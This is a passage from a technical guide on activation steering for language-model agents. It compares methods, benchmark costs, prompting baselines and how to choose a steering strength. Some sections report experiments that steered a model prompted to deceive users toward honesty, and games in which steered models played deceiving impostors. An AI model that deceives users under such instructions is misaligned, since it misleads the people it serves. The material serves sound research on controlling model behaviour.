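h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of good replies. Steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP) instead moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

At α = 1 this puts the token at its mirror image on the other side, and a larger α takes it further.

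The study gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts with instructions to deceive users or treat them coldly, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. "Uniform steering" in the table below means adding the same vector to every token.

| | Unsteered | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score, 0 to 100 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MMLU under honesty steering | 82.2 | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
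| Compassion score, 0 to 100 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| MMLU under compassion steering | 82.2 | about 75 | 78.3 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, StTP lost 16 points on MMLU, more than the uniform method it was meant to improve on did. The study attributes the loss to StTP shifting the activations of neutral text. In this model, the activations of ordinary exam questions lay around or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treated them as dishonest. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest replies about past failures, so it had not learned to put neutral text on the honest side.

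StMP used the same boundary and lost only about three points. Take an invented scale on which the boundary is at 0, good replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and bad replies average −1. With the study's own coefficients for honesty (4 for uniform steering, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP), tokens move by these distances:

| Token's projection | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (clearly bad) | 8 | 5.6 | 8 |
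| −0.1 (neutral, just below) | 8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| +0.1 (neutral, just above) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

StTP gives a neutral token just below the boundary nearly the full push, while StMP hardly moves it. The coefficient of 36 makes this worse because it sets the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. StTP preserved capability under honesty steering on Qwen3.6-27B, so the failure depends on where neutral text lies in a given model.

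StMP's advantage comes partly from weaker steering, since it had the smallest effect on both target behaviours. A fair comparison would raise its strength until honesty reached 75 and then measure MMLU. The study stopped at α = 4, the top of StMP's range, so how much MMLU would drop at equal effect is unknown.

The projection methods did better than uniform steering in long conversations, which matters for agents because they read their own output. Over ten turns of compassion steering, repetition of four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering but stayed stable under StMP. At coefficients of 4 and above, uniform steering also lengthened compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

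In one agent-like test, two copies of the steered model played impostors in a game of deception. Honesty steering with StTP cut the impostors' win rate from 51% to 5%, and StMP cut it to 20%. The study attributes the drop to honesty because, it argues, neither method measurably reduces capability. For StTP, that contradicts the study's own MMLU result for the same model and vector, so some of the lost games may reflect worse play.

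An engineer can check for this failure before generating any text by running tool schemas, tool results and earlier calls through the model and counting how many of their tokens fall below the boundary. If most do, the method will steer that text almost as heavily as uniform steering does.

### Rotating the activation instead of adding to it

Adding a vector usually lengthens the residual stream, and normalisation then shrinks the original content. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) instead rotates the activation, which keeps its length the same. The method chooses a plane that contains the steering direction and one other direction, turns the part of the activation in that plane by an angle θ, and leaves the rest unchanged.

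The method also rotates only at layers where the two sets of examples have average projections of opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, these are mainly the middle and later layers.

Geometry suggests that the fixed length matters less than a second property of rotation, which is that it limits how far the activation can move. If the part in the plane has length p relative to the whole activation, the cosine between the original and the rotated state is

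cos(h, h') = 1 − p²(1 − cos θ)

| Relative length p of the part in the plane | Cosine after 90° | Lowest possible cosine (180°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Direct addition has no such limit, so a large enough vector overwhelms everything else in the stream. Rescaling the stream afterward would restore its length, but not the balance between the vector and the original content. The limit can also make rotation too weak, because no angle will move the activation far if little of it lies in the plane. The effect of a given angle also depends on how many layers apply it. Anything that three steered layers otherwise leave unchanged turns by 3θ.

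Dang and Ngo tested eight models on five benchmarks of 100 questions each, using vectors that control refusal. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, for three methods: adding the vector directly, removing the activation's component along the steering direction, and rotating the activation.

| | Unsteered | Addition | Removal | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 64 | 86 | 88 |
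| Llama-3.2-1B | 43 | 12 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 | 0 | 76 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 81 | 92 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 0 | 94 | 93 |
| Average of all eight | 78.8 | 28.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Rotation preserved the scores well, although 100 questions are too few to rule out a loss of several points in one model. Removal did nearly as well on average, even though it doesn't preserve the activation's length. It limits how far the activation moves, because it can subtract only what the activation already has in the steering direction. This fits the idea that limiting the movement protects the model, though removal also reduced refusals less than rotation did.

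The comparison with addition is weaker evidence than it seems. A score of 0 means the addition was far too strong, and any sweep that included a benchmark would have ruled out that setting. In three models, addition also has exactly the same nonzero scores on all five benchmarks as Angular Steering, an earlier rotation method by Vu and Nguyen (2025). Scores from two different interventions are unlikely to match exactly, so one set of results may be a duplicate.

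Dang and Ngo claim that their method beats Angular Steering because the earlier method changes the activation's length. But the formula they give for Angular Steering replaces the part of the activation in the plane with another vector of the same length in the same plane, which by Pythagoras leaves the total length unchanged. The methods do differ in that Angular Steering points every token the same way within the plane, erasing differences between tokens that a rotation by a fixed angle preserves. Dang and Ngo report that removing either the new rotation or the layer rule causes a sharp decline. If both formulas preserve length, the decline isn't evidence that preserving length helps.

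### Training the model to tolerate the vector

Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to a steering vector on inputs where the vector should have no effect. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a method called KL-then-steer. The method trains the model on harmless requests to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without steering, then steers the trained model. The best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that worked on the original Llama 2 7B Chat. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, almost matched the original's.

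The approach suits jailbreaks because the requests where behaviour should change differ from those where it shouldn't. Flattery is harder because it occurs in ordinary conversation. If the training set contained ordinary conversations, the model would learn to ignore the vector where it was supposed to work.

For an agent, the training text could include tool schemas, calls and tool results. Training would then penalise any change in the probability of a brace or an argument name, while still letting the vector change the model's prose. The jailbreak and conversation results don't show whether this protects tool calls in practice. The method also loses one of steering's main conveniences, which is that it leaves the weights unchanged, and a new vector or a higher strength may require more training.

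### Restricting the output to valid calls

Constrained decoding works on the model's output probabilities and needs no change to the steering. At each step, the software checks which tokens could continue a valid call, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

P'(t) = P(t) / (sum of P over the permitted tokens), if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Restricting the model to permitted tokens works well when steering has moved probability to forbidden tokens without changing the ranking of the permitted ones. In the multiple-choice example where a steered model would have begun its reply with "Oh", permitting only the letters A to D would recover the right answer.

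If the order has changed, the result is a valid call with the wrong content. Suppose the user wants two seats on the train, and the steered model is about to write `"seats": "two"`. The schema requires a whole number, so the software forbids the opening quotation mark. With invented probabilities:

| Next token | `"` | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
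| After the restriction | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the software takes the most likely token, the agent books four seats. Without the restriction, the harness would have rejected `"two"`, and a retry or a person could have recovered the right number.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this trade-off in unsteered models. In the main test, Ray gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray either requested JSON in the prompt or used a decoder that enforced a minimal schema.

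| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

The overall share of right answers, including those in unusable JSON, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. A harness that discards invalid outputs would lose only about one point, because it couldn't have used the other lost answers anyway. But a harness can detect an invalid output and try again, whereas it would accept a wrong answer in valid JSON.

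Enforcing JSON output raised accuracy in SmolLM2-1.7B, which was poor at writing JSON when only prompted to. It lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 23.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately.

A test on calendar bookings produced a larger loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 200 calls with JSON requested in the prompt and 200 with the decoder enforcing the schema. All 400 were valid, but 91.5% had the right arguments in the first mode and only 48.0% in the second. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. One of the failed calls booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes.

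This result is puzzling, because the model already wrote valid calls without enforcement. If the prompt and sampling settings were otherwise the same, a decoder that blocked only invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The decoder's grammar was probably stricter than the validity check, perhaps because it fixed the order of the fields or the spacing. If so, some of the loss may come from forcing the model to write JSON in an unfamiliar layout, and a grammar that accepts the model's usual layout might avoid that loss.

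Ray recommends letting the model work out the answer in free text and enforcing the format afterwards. In a smaller study of four models, this produced correct answers in valid JSON 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for enforcing the format from the start and 24.5% for requesting it in the prompt. A steered agent could likewise reason in free text before writing a tool call in the enforced format, although steering would still affect the reasoning.

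The software around the model also affects schema validity. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, ran the same business tasks with one model through six Python implementations. Three had near-perfect schema validity, and the other three had substantially lower rates. Comparisons of steered and unsteered calls therefore need to use the same decoder and libraries. Even valid outputs often failed the study's content checks, especially when the task was to extract data from documents or answer questions about company policy.

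Three other limits matter more under steering. A text argument can contain almost any token, so a model stuck on one word can repeat it inside the quotation marks until it reaches the length limit, and the call never closes. A grammar that requires a call on every turn prevents the agent from asking a question or declining. Enforcement also removes an early warning, because the parse rate stays near 100% at strengths that would otherwise break the syntax. Logging how much probability the decoder removes at each step restores that warning. If the amount rises with α, the steered model is relying more on the decoder to write its calls.

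### Switching steering off while the call is written

Another way to protect the syntax is to steer the prompt and the reasoning but not the tool call. The harness sets α to zero when the model writes the marker that opens a call and restores it when the call closes. This would stop the vector from acting directly on the braces, argument names and values.

Switching steering off during a tool call wouldn't make the call independent of steering. Steering may already have affected the choice to make a call, and the steered reasoning and the stored results for earlier tokens still influence what the model writes. Recomputing those results without steering would remove their influence, but it would require processing the whole context again and might also remove some of the target effect. Switching off would also be a poor choice when the behaviour has to show in the call's arguments, for example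 when an engineer wants an agent to choose smaller payments.

No published study seems to have compared continuous steering with steering that stops during the call, using the same vector and requests. The Activation Steering Adapter comes closest, because it makes its only edit before the reply begins. Its steered calls mostly kept the right format but often named the wrong tool, which suggests that the choice of tool needs protection even when the syntax is valid. The study didn't include a version that kept steering throughout the call, so it is unclear how much damage stopping early prevented.

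There is better evidence on how much of the target effect would remain if tool calls were not steered. In the honesty experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, steering every token uniformly, including the prompt, raised the honesty score from 24 to 75, while steering only the reply raised it to 38. Much of the effect therefore depended on steering the prompt, which an engineer could still do without steering any tool calls. However, the study didn't test steering the prompt alone, and it may overstate the benefit of prompt steering for other uses, because its prompt contained an instruction to deceive that steering could weaken as the model read it.

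A direct test would run the same requests in four ways: unsteered, steered throughout, steered except during calls, and steered except during calls with the stored results recomputed without steering. If switching steering off during calls keeps the target effect and breaks fewer calls than steering throughout, it is worth the extra code. If fewer calls break only when the stored results are also recomputed, the damage comes mainly through those results. The test should check each call's tool and arguments as well as its syntax, and run without constrained decoding.

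## Choosing a setting, or a prompt instead

A sweep usually leaves several usable settings to choose from. The candidates should also include the unsteered model prompted for the behaviour, because a prompt takes minutes to write and needs no access to the model's activations. Two large comparisons of steering with prompting broadly favour prompting, but both tested chat replies, and steering does better in some cases.

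### A score for effect and quality together

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The aim was to make the model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

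O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, O is zero.

| C | I | F | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean suits this purpose because a method earns no points for putting the concept into garbled text or for leaving a fluent reply unchanged, as the last two rows show.

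Prompting scored 0.89 on average, and the best fine-tuning method scored 0.74. The best steering method, which trains its vector, scored 0.54. Steering with a difference of means, much like the vectors in contrastive activation addition, scored 0.24. Sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17, a result that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes. The steering methods scored lower than prompting and fine-tuning even though they could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on half of the instructions and tested on the other half.

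The judge's scores are too rough for small differences between methods to mean much, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.24 is large. In a check with five people, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, about the same as the correlation between one person's scores and another's (0.57).

### SteerScope

The harmonic mean covers only two side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured many more in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using a test suite called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on the same two models and 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods act on the model's activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

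SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the target effect, measured by the judge's concept score. Three describe the method: how well its effect carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets. The remaining eleven are side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of the replies
- scores on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that code can check)
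- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones.

For each side effect, they divide the change for the worse by the metric's full range, which gives a degradation dⱼ. The combined cost is the plain average:

cost = (1/11) · Σ dⱼ

A cost of 0.10 means that the eleven metrics worsened by an average of ten percentage points of their range.

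The strongest activation method was A-PSR, a version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*. It learns to imitate how a written prompt changes the activations, and it acts at every layer with a strength that varies from token to token. At the setting with the highest harmonic mean, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with combined costs of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method beat the main prompting baseline on target effect without also having a higher combined cost.

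This finding rules out only a method that has both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the prompt. It doesn't show that prompting is better than steering overall. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but also greater side effects, and some applications may need the stronger effect.

The choice also depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics. When every set was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the draws favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. An engineer building an agent may care mainly about following instructions and mathematics, so the separate scores are more useful than the average.

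In an average, gains on one score can also cancel losses on another. For example, a model that has become incoherent can't give useful help with a harmful request, so its safety score may rise as its other scores collapse.

Yang and colleagues also found that some methods slightly raised the 2B model's MMLU score at low steering strength. Reversing the vectors eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, which is further evidence that the gains were not noise.

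### How the aggregate changes the ranking

Whether steering or prompting does better depends on how a study combines effect and damage. The figures below are for Gemma-2-9B, tested on 50 concepts with English instructions. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model's score on a scale from 0 to 2. The "written prompt", the main prompting baseline, is an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. The "fixed prompt" is a template that tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

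| | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

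The fixed prompt scores highest on concept expression alone, and A-PSR has the highest harmonic mean. The written prompt reduces relevance and fluency combined the least. A-PSR scores lower than the written prompt on both relevance and fluency, but its larger target effect makes up for those losses in the harmonic mean.

The harmonic mean also leaves out the other nine side effects, which can be larger. A-PSR's losses of relevance and fluency in this table are about 10% and 5% of the range. If they were similar in the main test, a combined side-effect score of 0.12 implies that the other nine metrics worsened by about 13% on average. But for the 2B model, the same calculation gives about 14% for relevance and fluency and 10% for the rest.

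The amount of training data can also reverse the ranking. A-PSR was trained on 144 labelled examples per concept for the table above. In another test it had 24, and it raised the harmonic mean on the 9B model by 0.91, while the written prompt, which needs no labelled examples, raised it by 1.06. The model in that test also picked the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so the smaller training set may not explain the whole change.

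### The same vector in another language

Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without changing the vectors or strengths. The 2B model's results show that a method can keep its target effect while its side effects grow. Each cell gives the English figure first, then the average for the other four languages.

| | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
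|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector's losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled between languages, but an engineer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would conclude that the vector worked equally well in every language. In the 9B model, its fluency loss rose less, from 0.14 to 0.20, but its relevance loss rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

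These figures don't predict the effect of moving from a chat prompt to an agent's prompt, which is a different kind of change. But they show that a stable target effect is poor evidence of stable side effects, so both need testing in the agent.

### What the comparison leaves out

SteerScope doesn't test tool calls or long episodes. The replies the judge graded stop at 128 tokens, and even the maths solutions stop at 1,024. Five of the eleven side effects rely on the lenient scoring of ready-made answers, so a setting could have small combined side effects and still break tool calls.

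The models are also small. Prompting may work better in larger models, since its average score in AxBench rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the score for difference-of-means steering stayed at 0.24. But two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

The comparison may understate how well the simpler steering methods work, because SteerScope applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models. In AxBench, the difference of means scored higher at layer 10 of the 2B model (0.30) than at layer 20 (0.18). An engineer who searched for the best layer might find a better trade-off.

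The task is also unusual because bringing an unrelated topic into a reply almost inevitably makes the reply less relevant, whereas making an agent more cautious need not. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that whether steering beats prompting depends on the kind of behaviour. On personality traits, steering a Llama model scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The study suggests that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

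*RealControlBench* (2026) covers some of what SteerScope omits. It tests whether steering makes a model ask for a missing argument or decline when no tool is available, and it applies a fixed vector over several turns. Some of its cases adapt multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark.

### When steering is the better choice

An operator can adjust the strength of a steering vector continuously, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt. In their work on tunable call rates, Chen and colleagues used one vector to produce a range of trade-offs between the number of tool calls and the accuracy of the answers. An operator could choose a different trade-off as the price of a search changed.

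Steering can also have a stronger effect than a prompt, as A-PSR did in SteerScope, but a blunter prompt is worth trying first. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt raised concept expression slightly more than A-PSR did, but it also reduced relevance more. On the 2B model, the fixed prompt raised concept expression by only 0.77, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR.

Some instructions work poorly because they go against a model's default behaviour. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared prompting and steering on five tasks in four models with up to 32 billion parameters. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a maths problem. Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and giving the maths answer in plain text. They suggest that the models tend to box their answers by default, which the plain-text instruction has to overcome.

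Their method, Prefix Steering, adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there. It often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more capability, even when the behaviour appeared only after some reasoning. Brief steering is therefore a sensible third option, alongside a prompt and a constant vector. But their rule for choosing a strength is too loose for most agents, because it accepts any setting that keeps 80% of the unsteered capability score, which would allow a benchmark score to fall from 50 to 40.

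A prompt may also lose its influence in a long conversation. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) tested occupational roles over 30 turns, and in the late turns steering kept a Qwen model in its role better than the prompt did. Part of steering's lead came from prompted replies that hit the length limit, which the study counted as failures, but without those turns the lead was still 14.6 percentage points. Steering failed in a Llama model, where none of 103 combinations of position and strength raised average adherence to the role above the unsteered level.

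Finally, an engineer may want to keep the instruction out of the context, because a user might persuade the model to reveal it and text in a tool result can contradict it. A steering vector adds no text to reveal or contradict, although text in the context can still influence a steered model.

### Fixing one setting

The engineer has to fix one setting before the final test, whichever method wins. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength for each method on separate data, then apply three pass-or-fail tests. The setting must control the behaviour, preserve scores on general benchmarks, and keep its control when the prompt changes, for example through a role-play introduction or text encoded in Base64. When several strengths do about equally well, the researchers prefer one whose neighbouring strengths also do well over one that stands alone. This is a good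 rule for an agent, since the effective strength may shift when the context changes.

They report all three results for two steering methods in four models, using refusal as the behaviour. None of the eight combinations passed the first test. Contrastive activation addition passed the benchmark test in every model, which shows that a setting can preserve benchmark performance and still fail to change behaviour as intended.

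For the third test, Ding and colleagues divide control in the changed prompt by control in the original, and the only pass shows a weakness in this measure. In Gemma-7B, the worst change lowered the probability of the intended answer from 0.58 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83, which passed. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a ratio of 0.66, which failed. Gemma passed despite ending at a lower level because it started with less control. Pass-or-fail limits should therefore apply to the levels of control as well as to the ratios.

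### A worked choice

Suppose an engineer wants a travel-booking agent to correct users' mistaken assumptions more often. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the final test, the engineer sets three limits:

1. The agent must correct at least ten percentage points more mistakes than it does without steering.
2. On each protected benchmark, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change must be above −3 points. This is the capability budget.
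3. At least 90% of episodes with 20 tool calls must contain no broken call, before any retries.

The engineer will take the strength with the largest target effect among those that meet all three. For simplicity, we assume the target effect is the same in chat and in the agent, but a real test would have to check this.

| Relative strength η | Target effect (points) | Worst benchmark, lower bound (points) | Valid calls | Episodes with all 20 calls valid |
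|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +6 | −0.8 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 0.2 | +14 | −1.6 | 99.7% | 94% |
| 0.3 | +23 | −2.7 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.4 | +27 | −5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The engineer should choose a strength of 0.2. A strength of 0.1 does too little, and 0.4 fails both the benchmark limit and the tool-call limit. A strength of 0.3 stays within the benchmark limit and has a target effect nine points larger than 0.2, but in the agent it would break at least one tool call in 18% of episodes, compared with 6% at 0.2. An engineer who tested only chat replies and benchmarks would miss these failures and choose 0.3.

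Which settings pass depends on the limits as well as the measurements. If the third limit allowed one retry, and retries repaired half of the broken calls, about 90.5% of episodes at 0.3 would have no lasting failure, and that strength would narrowly pass. The engineer has to decide whether to count retries before seeing the table. Otherwise, they could change the rule to fit a setting they already prefer.

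The test also needs enough calls to allow for sampling error. To keep 90% of 20-call episodes intact, the agent can break at most 0.53% of its calls. Three failures in 1,000 calls match the measured rate for η = 0.2, and that rate of 0.3% is low enough. But the 95% upper limit is 0.77%, and at that rate only 86% of episodes would stay intact. Nine failures in 3,000 calls have an upper limit of 0.52%, which just meets the requirement.

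The prompted model should take the same tests, because an added instruction can also change an agent's tool calls. If a prompt raised the correction rate by 15 points, with a lower bound of −1.0 and 99.8% valid calls, it would beat steering at 0.2 on every measure. If it raised the rate by only eight points, it would fail to meet the first limit, and steering would be the better choice.

### What to report

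Readers can judge a steered agent only if they know what the engineer changed, how the engineer chose the setting and what the tests covered. A report should state:

1. The model, the harness, the tools and the sampling settings, including any retries or constrained decoding.
2. How the engineer built the vector, the layers and token positions where it acts, and any rule that switches it on or off.
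3. The coefficient α, the length of the vector, the average length of the residual stream and the resulting relative strength η.
4. Every strength tested, the rule for choosing among them, the limits set in advance, and which data served for the choice and which for the final test.
5. The target effect in the agent itself, compared with the unsteered model, a prompted model and several matched random directions.
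6. The share of outputs that were incoherent or reached the length limit, with a clear statement of whether the other results include them.
7. The change on each benchmark with its confidence interval, as well as any combined score and its formula.
8. The number of attempted calls, and how many parsed, fitted the schema and ran, broken down by tool.
9. How many decisions steering corrected, broke or changed from one mistake to another, separately for each correct action. For gated steering, this includes the damage rate among the correct decisions that the gate selected.
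10. How many episodes ended in the right state, ended in the wrong state or reached the step limit, and how many steps they took.
11. Changes in behaviours that the vector was not meant to affect, since Ong and colleagues found such changes to be common even in intact text.
12. The languages, tools and episode lengths that the tests did not cover.
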